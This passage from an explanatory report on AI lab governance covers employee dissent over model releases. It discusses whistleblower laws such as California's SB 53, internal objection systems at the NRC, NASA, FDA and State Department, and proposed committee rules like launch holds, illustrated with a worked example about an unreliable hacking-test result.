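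Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. Bernie Sanders said that he and Casar would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI. The News International reports that three senators from opposite ends of the debate came to support the same bill. But the House had only four working days left before the November election, and Solender found no sign that its Republican leaders considered the matter urgent. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

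OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra 20 days after Coxon resigned, and Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models about 12 weeks after he resigned. His resignation may not have caused either decision. GPT-6.1 Astra had done badly on OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI had already paused some of its training in August, before Coxon said anything. NPR reports that the Hugging Face breach contributed to his decision to resign. The breach also gave labs their own reasons to slow down, so the resignation and the pauses may share a cause.

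The publicity probably made it more damaging for a lab to be seen taking risks, and an executive who was already undecided about a launch might have considered that. Nobody has produced evidence that this happened.

### Speaking together

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems so that safety work could catch up. Korbak and colleagues write that 394 of the signers worked at OpenAI, and credit Wang with coining the term "pacing" for this.

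Objecting with many others is much safer than objecting alone. Suppose a company would dismiss three signers of a letter, chosen at random. If only three people sign, they all lose their jobs, but if 394 sign, each faces a risk of less than 1%. The letter's organisers face a higher risk, because executives don't pick at random. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of AI labs asked for the right to warn the public about risks, and every current OpenAI employee among them signed anonymously.

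It is also harder to blame an opinion on one person's temperament when many people share it. But a letter that a thousand people at competing companies can all sign has to be general. Most of them won't have seen the test results for a particular model, and those who have can't publish them. People can also see that their colleagues have signed and may treat that as evidence, so the signatures aren't a thousand independent judgements.

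The letter's vocabulary spread fast. On August 18 OpenAI announced its training pauses under a title that began "Pacing model development", and Amodei later titled his essays *We Must Pace the Frontier*. This fits slow, unacknowledged minority influence quite well, but the breach that prompted the letter would also have pushed executives in the same direction. The letter's supporters can fairly say that it gave leaders a name for slowing down and evidence that many of their staff would support it, which matters to chief executives who remember the OpenAI staff revolt of November 2023.

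In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quotes a warning from current and former employees about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". A court may therefore consider the employees' joint warning, whether or not their executives acted on it. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators details of similar incidents. If so, employees willing to talk would be more valuable to investigators.

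### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, is the main American law on this subject. It bars a frontier developer from punishing certain employees for disclosing information, or from using a contract to stop them. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" because of a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the state's law on frontier AI. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as one involving a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

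The protection for reporting a catastrophic risk covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises this as very narrow. It probably covers an evaluator who tests for dangerous abilities but not a pretraining researcher like Coxon. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that if the company has broken the law, California's older whistleblower rules cover anyone who reports it, including employees outside that group, provided their contract is under California law.

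SB 53's protection also depends on whom the employee tells. The text that FindLaw reproduces lists the state attorney general, federal authorities, a person with authority over the employee, and certain colleagues with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Journalists, outside evaluators and readers of X are not on the list. The law would therefore give little protection to someone whose employer objects to private chats with a researcher at another organisation.

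Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, if a covered employee sues and shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

Since August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act has extended the EU's general whistleblower directive to breaches of the act. The directive protects staff, contractors and former employees, including some who go public, for instance when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent. But the report has to concern a breach, or conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. The protection also works through the national laws of EU countries, so it may be of little use to an engineer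 dismissed by a lab in San Francisco.

No U.S. federal law deals specifically with AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, and the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) did not list it among enacted laws in August. Employees who won a case under the bill could get their jobs back and double the pay they had lost.

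| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force | Bill in committee as of June 2026 |
| Who has protection | Staff who handle critical safety risks; other staff only for reporting illegal conduct | Staff, contractors, former staff and others with a work connection | Staff and contractors |
| What they can report | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | Breaches of the AI Act | Security lapses, breaches of federal law, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
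| Can they go public? | No protection under SB 53 | Yes, under certain conditions | Not expressly; the bill covers reports to Congress, federal authorities and managers |
| Does it cover disagreement over a lawful release? | Only if the employee reasonably believes the danger is catastrophic | Generally not | Only if the danger is substantial and specific |

Money might persuade more people to come forward. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. In health care, American law often gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that New York City's council has considered a similar reward for people who report violations by AI companies. However, a reward that depends on a fine would not help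 someone whose employer has broken no rule.

Most arguments about releases fall outside these whistleblower laws. An evaluator who thought GPT-4o's behaviour felt slightly off, or who wanted two more weeks of testing on general principle, would not be reporting a crime or a specific catastrophe, so the laws would offer little help if the lab punished them.

An evaluator with a more serious worry is in a stronger position and has a reason to raise it internally first. SB 53 may protect a covered employee who writes to a manager before the launch about a specific danger on the scale the law requires, because managers count as recipients of protected disclosures. It would not protect the employee for posting the same warning publicly, although the post would reach more people.

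## Committee rules that strengthen or weaken an objection

Whistleblower laws don't cover most disagreements about a release, so an objector depends largely on the lab's own committee rules. Four US government agencies have formal systems for internal dissent, and their records show how staff use such rules and how managers can get around them.

### How nuclear regulators disagree

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, gives employees two ways to object. They can file a non-concurrence against a draft that colleagues are still reviewing, or a differing professional opinion (DPO) against a position the agency has adopted. In its directive on DPOs, the NRC (2023) asks objectors to explain what could happen if the agency doesn't change course and to propose alternatives. A panel of experts who had no part in the decision reviews the objection,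 and the objector can suggest members. A senior manager then decides and gives reasons. The objector can appeal to the agency's top staff official or, in some cases, to the commissioners.

Few people file DPOs. The NRC (2014) counted 28 in about ten years, although it makes hundreds or thousands of decisions a year. It surveyed the 12 objectors who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said managers had heard their views, seven said the process had added value to the final decision, and six had received an award. But the survey left out everyone who had quit, including anyone who quit because of how the agency treated their objection.

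An older audit, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000), was less favourable. Of the 27 people interviewed who had experience with the process, only nine thought the agency had directly addressed their issue, though 18 would use the process again. One case had been open for about nine years. A former employee said he had left because colleagues and managers became hostile after he filed.

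These counts don't show how many DPOs reversed a decision, and most of the outcomes the agency describes are smaller changes. By the end of 2005, the NRC had closed two of the nine DPOs it had accepted since May 2004, and both led to better procedures (NRC, 2006). In one, the panel upheld the staff's analysis of pipe supports at a nuclear plant but recommended that inspectors look at the issue again.

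*NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case in which an objection failed even though the review panel accepted most of it. One of two emergency generators for a reactor at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona had exploded. The licence allowed the reactor to run for 10 days without it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) extended this to 21 days and then 62. Troy Pruett, who oversaw the agency's inspectors there, filed two differing professional opinions (DPOs). The panel found that staff had not independently checked the owner's risk estimates for the first extension, and that the agency had refused another plant's request even though it was not discernibly different from Palo Verde's. But most of the panel still supported the approvals.

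Managers had chosen three of the panel's four members, and Lochbaum, a longtime critic of the agency, thinks this explains the result. The panel could also have believed that the staff had done the paperwork badly but that running the reactor was safe enough. The 62 days were over by the time the senior manager ruled in June 2017, so Pruett could affect only later cases.

In an NRC survey of people who had filed non-concurrences, 25% of respondents said that supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them afterwards, and only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding (Government Executive, 2014). According to a study released with the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), the inspector general confirmed several lower ratings but could not show that the objections had caused them. These surveys were small. In *NRC’s Reprisal Study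 Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018) reports figures he obtained showing that 100% of DPO filers who responded in 2016 had experienced negative consequences by their own account, but he warns that this could be a single person.

### NASA after Columbia

The board that investigated the Columbia accident recommended an independent engineering authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA first planned to give this authority to separate officials, but later gave it to senior people in its existing engineering and safety organisations. Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023), in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, describe the arrangement at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Project managers control budgets and schedules, while engineers, safety staff and medical officers with "technical authority" have separate funding and report through their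 own chains to NASA's Administrator.

A NASA employee who can't accept a decision notifies someone in one of these chains. The two sides agree on what the dispute is about, and each describes the risks as it sees them. If the employee isn't satisfied with the resulting decision, they can appeal to the next level, and eventually to the Administrator. NASA also expects people with technical authority to look for colleagues who may disagree. Under such a rule, someone should have gone to Rodney Rocha, the engineer who wrote an angry e-mail about the missing pictures of Columbia's wing but never sent it.

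But NASA expects a dissenter to bring "a well-supported argument" based on data, and Rocha wanted the pictures because he didn't have that data. A lab that copies this system should let a reviewer object on the grounds that a test is missing.

NASA says in an older training presentation, *Dissenting Opinion Process*, that it has "numerous examples" of dissents that led to changes, but there is no regular public count. The process is also limited when the dispute is with the people at the top. In July 2025, FLYING reported that more than 280 current and former employees had addressed a formal dissent about White House policies to the interim administrator, who was also a member of the president's cabinet. The administration defended its priorities. In February 2026, NASA reported that its outside safety panel had named technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges.

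### Drug reviewers and diplomats

At the FDA, reviewers in the drug centre can take a scientific dispute to an ombudsman or to the next level of management. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, compared this system with the NRC's and found that an FDA official who goes against a recommendation must write a memo explaining why. Ellis Unger used this system when he unsuccessfully appealed the approval of eteplirsen. Harrison found that the FDA evaluated the system only through staff surveys, so outsiders can't tell whether Unger's experience was typical.

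The State Department's Dissent Channel grew out of diplomats' protests over the Vietnam War. President Nixon wanted the department to fire the signers of one letter, but The Foreign Service Journal (2023) reports that they kept their jobs. Since 1972, employees have been able to send dissenting messages about policy to the Policy Planning Staff, which brings them to the secretary of state and other senior officials. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State’s “Dissent Channel”*, the rules provide for "serious, high-level review, and response". They don't require the department to change anything. The Foreign Service Journal reports that a staff group complained about this from the start.

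Diplomats sent more than 250 messages through the State Department's dissent channel in its first three decades, but annual use ranged from 30 messages in 1977 to two in 2000, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2011). The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service* reported in the early 1980s that many officers were afraid to use the channel under President Reagan, though under President Carter they had felt encouraged, or at least not stigmatized. The written rules protected officers under both presidents. The department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* (1998) makes retaliation subject to disciplinary action, but The Dissenter's *US Government Employees View Dissent Channels As Risky* reports that a watchdog group found little evidence that the department holds retaliators accountable.

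Even a warning that reaches the right person may come too late. Twenty-three employees at the U.S. embassy in Kabul used the State Department's dissent channel in July 2021 to warn that the Afghan government could soon collapse, the Wall Street Journal reported. Secretary of State Antony Blinken read the message, but Kabul fell about a month later.

| System | Who hears the objection | Published use | Known effect |
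|---|---|---|---|
| NRC differing professional opinion | A panel of experts, then a senior manager | 28 from 2004 to 2014 | Mostly better procedures |
| NASA formal dissent | Technical authorities, up to the Administrator | No regular count | NASA says dissents have led to changes |
| FDA scientific dispute process | An ombudsman and successive levels of management | No regular count | Did not stop the approval of eteplirsen |
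| State Department Dissent Channel | Policy Planning Staff and senior officials | More than 250 in three decades | More often on later thinking than on the decision at hand |

None of these records gives the share of objections that changed a decision. Harrison reports that his interviewees largely agreed the NRC would keep its procedures even if objections never changed a decision, because staff should be able to get a formal answer. A lab that wants objections to improve its releases needs stronger rules than a right to a formal answer.

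### Choosing the members

If an executive can drop a committee member, that member has to weigh each objection against the chance of being kept on. The Chinese company directors described earlier tended to dissent when they or the chair were about to leave. A lab could appoint reviewers for a single fixed term and let only the board remove them, and only for a stated reason. OpenAI's leadership instead appoints SAG's members for renewable one-year terms.

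Protecting a committee member's seat does little if the member can't get information. The NASA Office of Inspector General (2025) surveyed members of the boards that review NASA's projects and concluded that they may need faster access to data and more freedom to speak without undue influence. Executives can also leave a protected critic on one committee and send difficult releases to another. At the NRC, one panel member had to check his own calculations.

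In *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposes a team that checks how well a company manages its risks and reports to the board instead of to senior management. This would give the board a more independent source of information, and the team could also receive complaints from whistleblowers. Schuett acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence for these benefits and that such a team would add friction.

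The number of safety specialists also matters. The best evidence that even one can make a difference comes from courts. In *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine*, Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller (1998) studied panels of three US appeals judges. When legal doctrine conflicted with the judges' likely political preferences, panels from a single party followed it about a third of the time, while panels with one judge from the other party followed it about 60% of the time. Cross and Tiller suggest that the lone judge could expose the majority's disregard for doctrine by writing a dissent. A safety specialist whose objections stay within the committee lacks that power and would probably need a second specialist. The second should come from a different team, because a lab can satisfy a quota by appointing two people who report to the same manager.

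*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) covers several design choices, including who sits on the board, whether its decisions bind the company, and what resources it has. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board whose majority advised against even a limited trial of Taser-armed drones. The company announced plans for such drones in 2022 anyway. Nine members resigned and Axon paused the project, so the group resignation had more effect than the majority vote.

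### Getting doubts on paper before the boss speaks

When committee members write down their views before a discussion, they can't base their initial opinions on what the first speaker says. But members who learn one another's preferences too early pay less attention to facts. Each member should therefore write down their most worrying test result and an estimate of the risk, and the chair should circulate the results before the estimates.

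Reviewers' notes can easily become a formality. If the form has a box for "no concerns", busy reviewers will tick it. Managers can also settle the matter privately beforehand, so the notes all repeat an agreed position. A chair can make both harder by asking for the notes as soon as the test results are ready and requiring every member to name at least one weakness in the evidence.

The most senior person should usually speak last. In *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (2013), Tost, Gino and Larrick found that formal leaders who felt powerful talked more, and that their teams communicated less openly and performed worse. Thiokol's managers reversed their advice against launching Challenger after a senior NASA engineer reacted to it with dismay. The economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen showed that having the least expert people speak first isn't always best, because experts who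 care about their reputations may still follow the first speaker. Written notes also help with that problem.

An executive who stays silent in the meeting can still influence everyone in it. If the company has already announced a launch date, committee members know what the chief executive wants. A lab that takes a rule of executive silence seriously would keep the date provisional until the committee has finished.

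### What the board reads and what the objector gets back

A supervisor at Google reportedly removed a recommendation about Bard. A lab can prevent this by letting objectors write a page that nobody else may edit and attaching it to the file that goes to the chief executive and the board. The State Department has a version of this rule, which exempts Dissent Channel messages from the review staff normally need before they speak publicly on the department's business (State Department, 2026).

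Managers can still bury a written objection in a 300-page file or send it to the board after the launch. The board should get the objection when the chief executive does, with a one-line notice that it exists. In one paper on reactor inspections, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told the commissioners directly that a colleague had filed a non-concurrence, a formal statement of disagreement.

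The objector should also get a written answer. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments on people who had to justify their judgements. People thought more carefully if they knew in advance that they would have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they didn't know. People who had already committed themselves tended to defend what they had done. An executive who overrides an objection should therefore write down the reasons before the launch, for directors who have not yet said what they think.

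If a rule requires only that the executive reply to an objection in writing, "we considered the concern and judged the risk acceptable" would satisfy it. The Dissenter reports that replies in the Dissent Channel commonly don't address the merits. A stronger rule would require the executive to respond to the specific test result and say what evidence would change the decision.

Written objections and replies may also help people outside the agency later. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) in September, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur asked the NRC for every dissent that staff had filed about its current overhaul of nuclear rules, along with management's responses. If staff had objected only in conversation, there would have been no written dissents to request.

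### Whether an objection pauses the launch

A release can go ahead even when all of these rules work as intended. A DPO can't stop the NRC from adopting a position, because employees can file one only after the position is adopted. Non-concurrences come earlier, but historically took 59 business days to resolve. In March 2026 the agency set a target of 11 to 15 business days for non-concurrences and cut the target for DPOs from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff who handle an objection now work on nothing else until they finish. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 business days, but that is too few cases to show whether faster reviews are as thorough.

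Eleven days is still too long to check an objection before a launch on Thursday. A lab would need a hold, a rule that delays the launch while staff check the objection. Executives can get around a hold in several ways, such as calling the launch a "preview" or letting a five-day hold run out without giving the objector the computing power for the test. A good rule would cover any access by outsiders and count the days only from the start of the test.

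The NRC also now ranks objections by safety importance before deciding how much effort to spend on them. This saves time, but an objector often wants an investigation because nobody knows how important the problem is. If a manager who favours the launch does the ranking, a low rank amounts to overriding the objection without written reasons.

### An objection two days before launch

Suppose a lab plans to release a model on Thursday. It requires stronger safeguards for any model that succeeds in at least 20% of its hacking tests, and this one succeeded in 30 of 200, or 15%. On Tuesday morning a reviewer reads the logs and finds that 60 of the attempts crashed because of a fault in the testing software, which counted them as failures by the model. Without those attempts, the success rate is:

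30/140 = 21%

The crashed tests may have been harder than the rest, so 21% isn't reliable either. If staff reran the 60 tests, the overall rate could be anywhere from 15% to 45%. The rerun would take two days.

At a lab with a purely advisory committee, the reviewer raises the problem at a meeting on Wednesday. The executive in charge of the launch speaks first, says customers are expecting the model, and asks whether anyone can show that it is dangerous. The reviewer can't, and two colleagues who had noticed odd entries in the logs say nothing. The chair reports that the committee supports the launch and that "one member raised a question about test reliability". The chief executive approves the release that evening, and the rerun happens the following week. If it shows a rate of 24%, the lab can add safeguards, but customers will already have had the model for days.

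At a lab with the protections described above, the members write their notes on Tuesday afternoon. The two colleagues mention the odd log entries without knowing that anyone else is worried. The chair reads out all three notes before the executive speaks, and one of the colleagues signs the reviewer's request for a hold. The lab delays the launch while staff rerun the 60 tests.

If the model succeeds in 12 of the 60, its overall rate is 42/200, or 21%, and it needs the stronger safeguards. If it succeeds in 6, the rate is 18% and the lab launches on Monday, four days late. The chief executive can still refuse to wait, but must explain to the board in writing before the launch why a rate that might be as high as 45% is acceptable.

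The reviewer could turn out to be wrong, and the delay would then have cost money for nothing. Suppose the delay costs $20 million and there is a 30% chance that the rerun shows the model needs stronger safeguards. Waiting is worthwhile if launching without them would cause an average loss of more than:

$20 million / 0.3 = $67 million

The protections don't guarantee a better result. The two colleagues might have written nothing, or the chief executive might have had a persuasive answer. But the reviewer needed to show only that a number was unreliable, which was possible in two days, whereas the advisory committee had in effect asked for proof of danger.

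### Obstruction, rivals and blame

Executives may fear that reviewers would use holds to block everything. At the NRC, Nuclear News reports about ten formal objections a year or fewer, out of thousands of decisions. However, employees there had reasons to fear filing, and a procedure that could stop a launch would be more tempting to misuse. People can also delay a decision without filing, for instance by threatening a formal dissent. Hyde and colleagues call such situations "churn." A deadline for filing would force these people to make their case or drop it.

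Time limits keep the cost of mistaken holds fairly low. Suppose a lab plans 12 releases a year, all of them safe, and six reviewers each wrongly object to 5% of them, independently of one another. If any reviewer can impose a ten-day hold, the lab loses about 32 days a year. Now suppose that one reviewer can hold a release for only two days, and that a second has to agree before the hold can last ten. The expected delay is then:

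12 × (0.265 × 2 + 0.033 × 8) = 9.5 days

Here 0.265 is the chance that at least one reviewer objects to a release, and 0.033 is the chance that at least two do.

A rule that always required two objectors would save more time, but it would fail when only one person understands the problem. A biologist on a committee of software engineers may not be able to find someone qualified to agree in one afternoon. The two-day hold gives the biologist time to find a second expert, perhaps from outside the committee. That expert would only have to agree that the missing test could change the decision, not that the model is dangerous.

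Delay is a stronger argument against holds when a rival is about to release a comparable model with weaker safeguards. Customers may switch, and the careful lab may lose money and influence without making anyone safer. This is a good argument against holds that last for months, but a weak one against waiting two days for a test. The chief executive and the board should decide on any longer delay, since they can weigh what rivals are doing. They could also exempt urgent security fixes, or let a few trusted customers use the model while testing continues. If managers know that a late objection can delay a release by ten days, they have a reason to show reviewers the test results earlier.

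Holds could also blur responsibility. After a disaster, a chief executive might say that any reviewer could have stopped the launch and none did, while each reviewer had assumed that someone else was checking. Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applies a common corporate model to this problem. Product teams are responsible for their products' risks, risk management specialists advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check the work of both. Under this arrangement, an expired hold would never count as approval. The chief executive would still have to sign the release, and each reviewer would sign only for the tests they had examined.

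The auditors could also keep the figures missing from the agencies' records. Once a year, they could tell the board how many objections staff filed, how many changed a release, how many later proved right, and whether the objectors' performance ratings fell.
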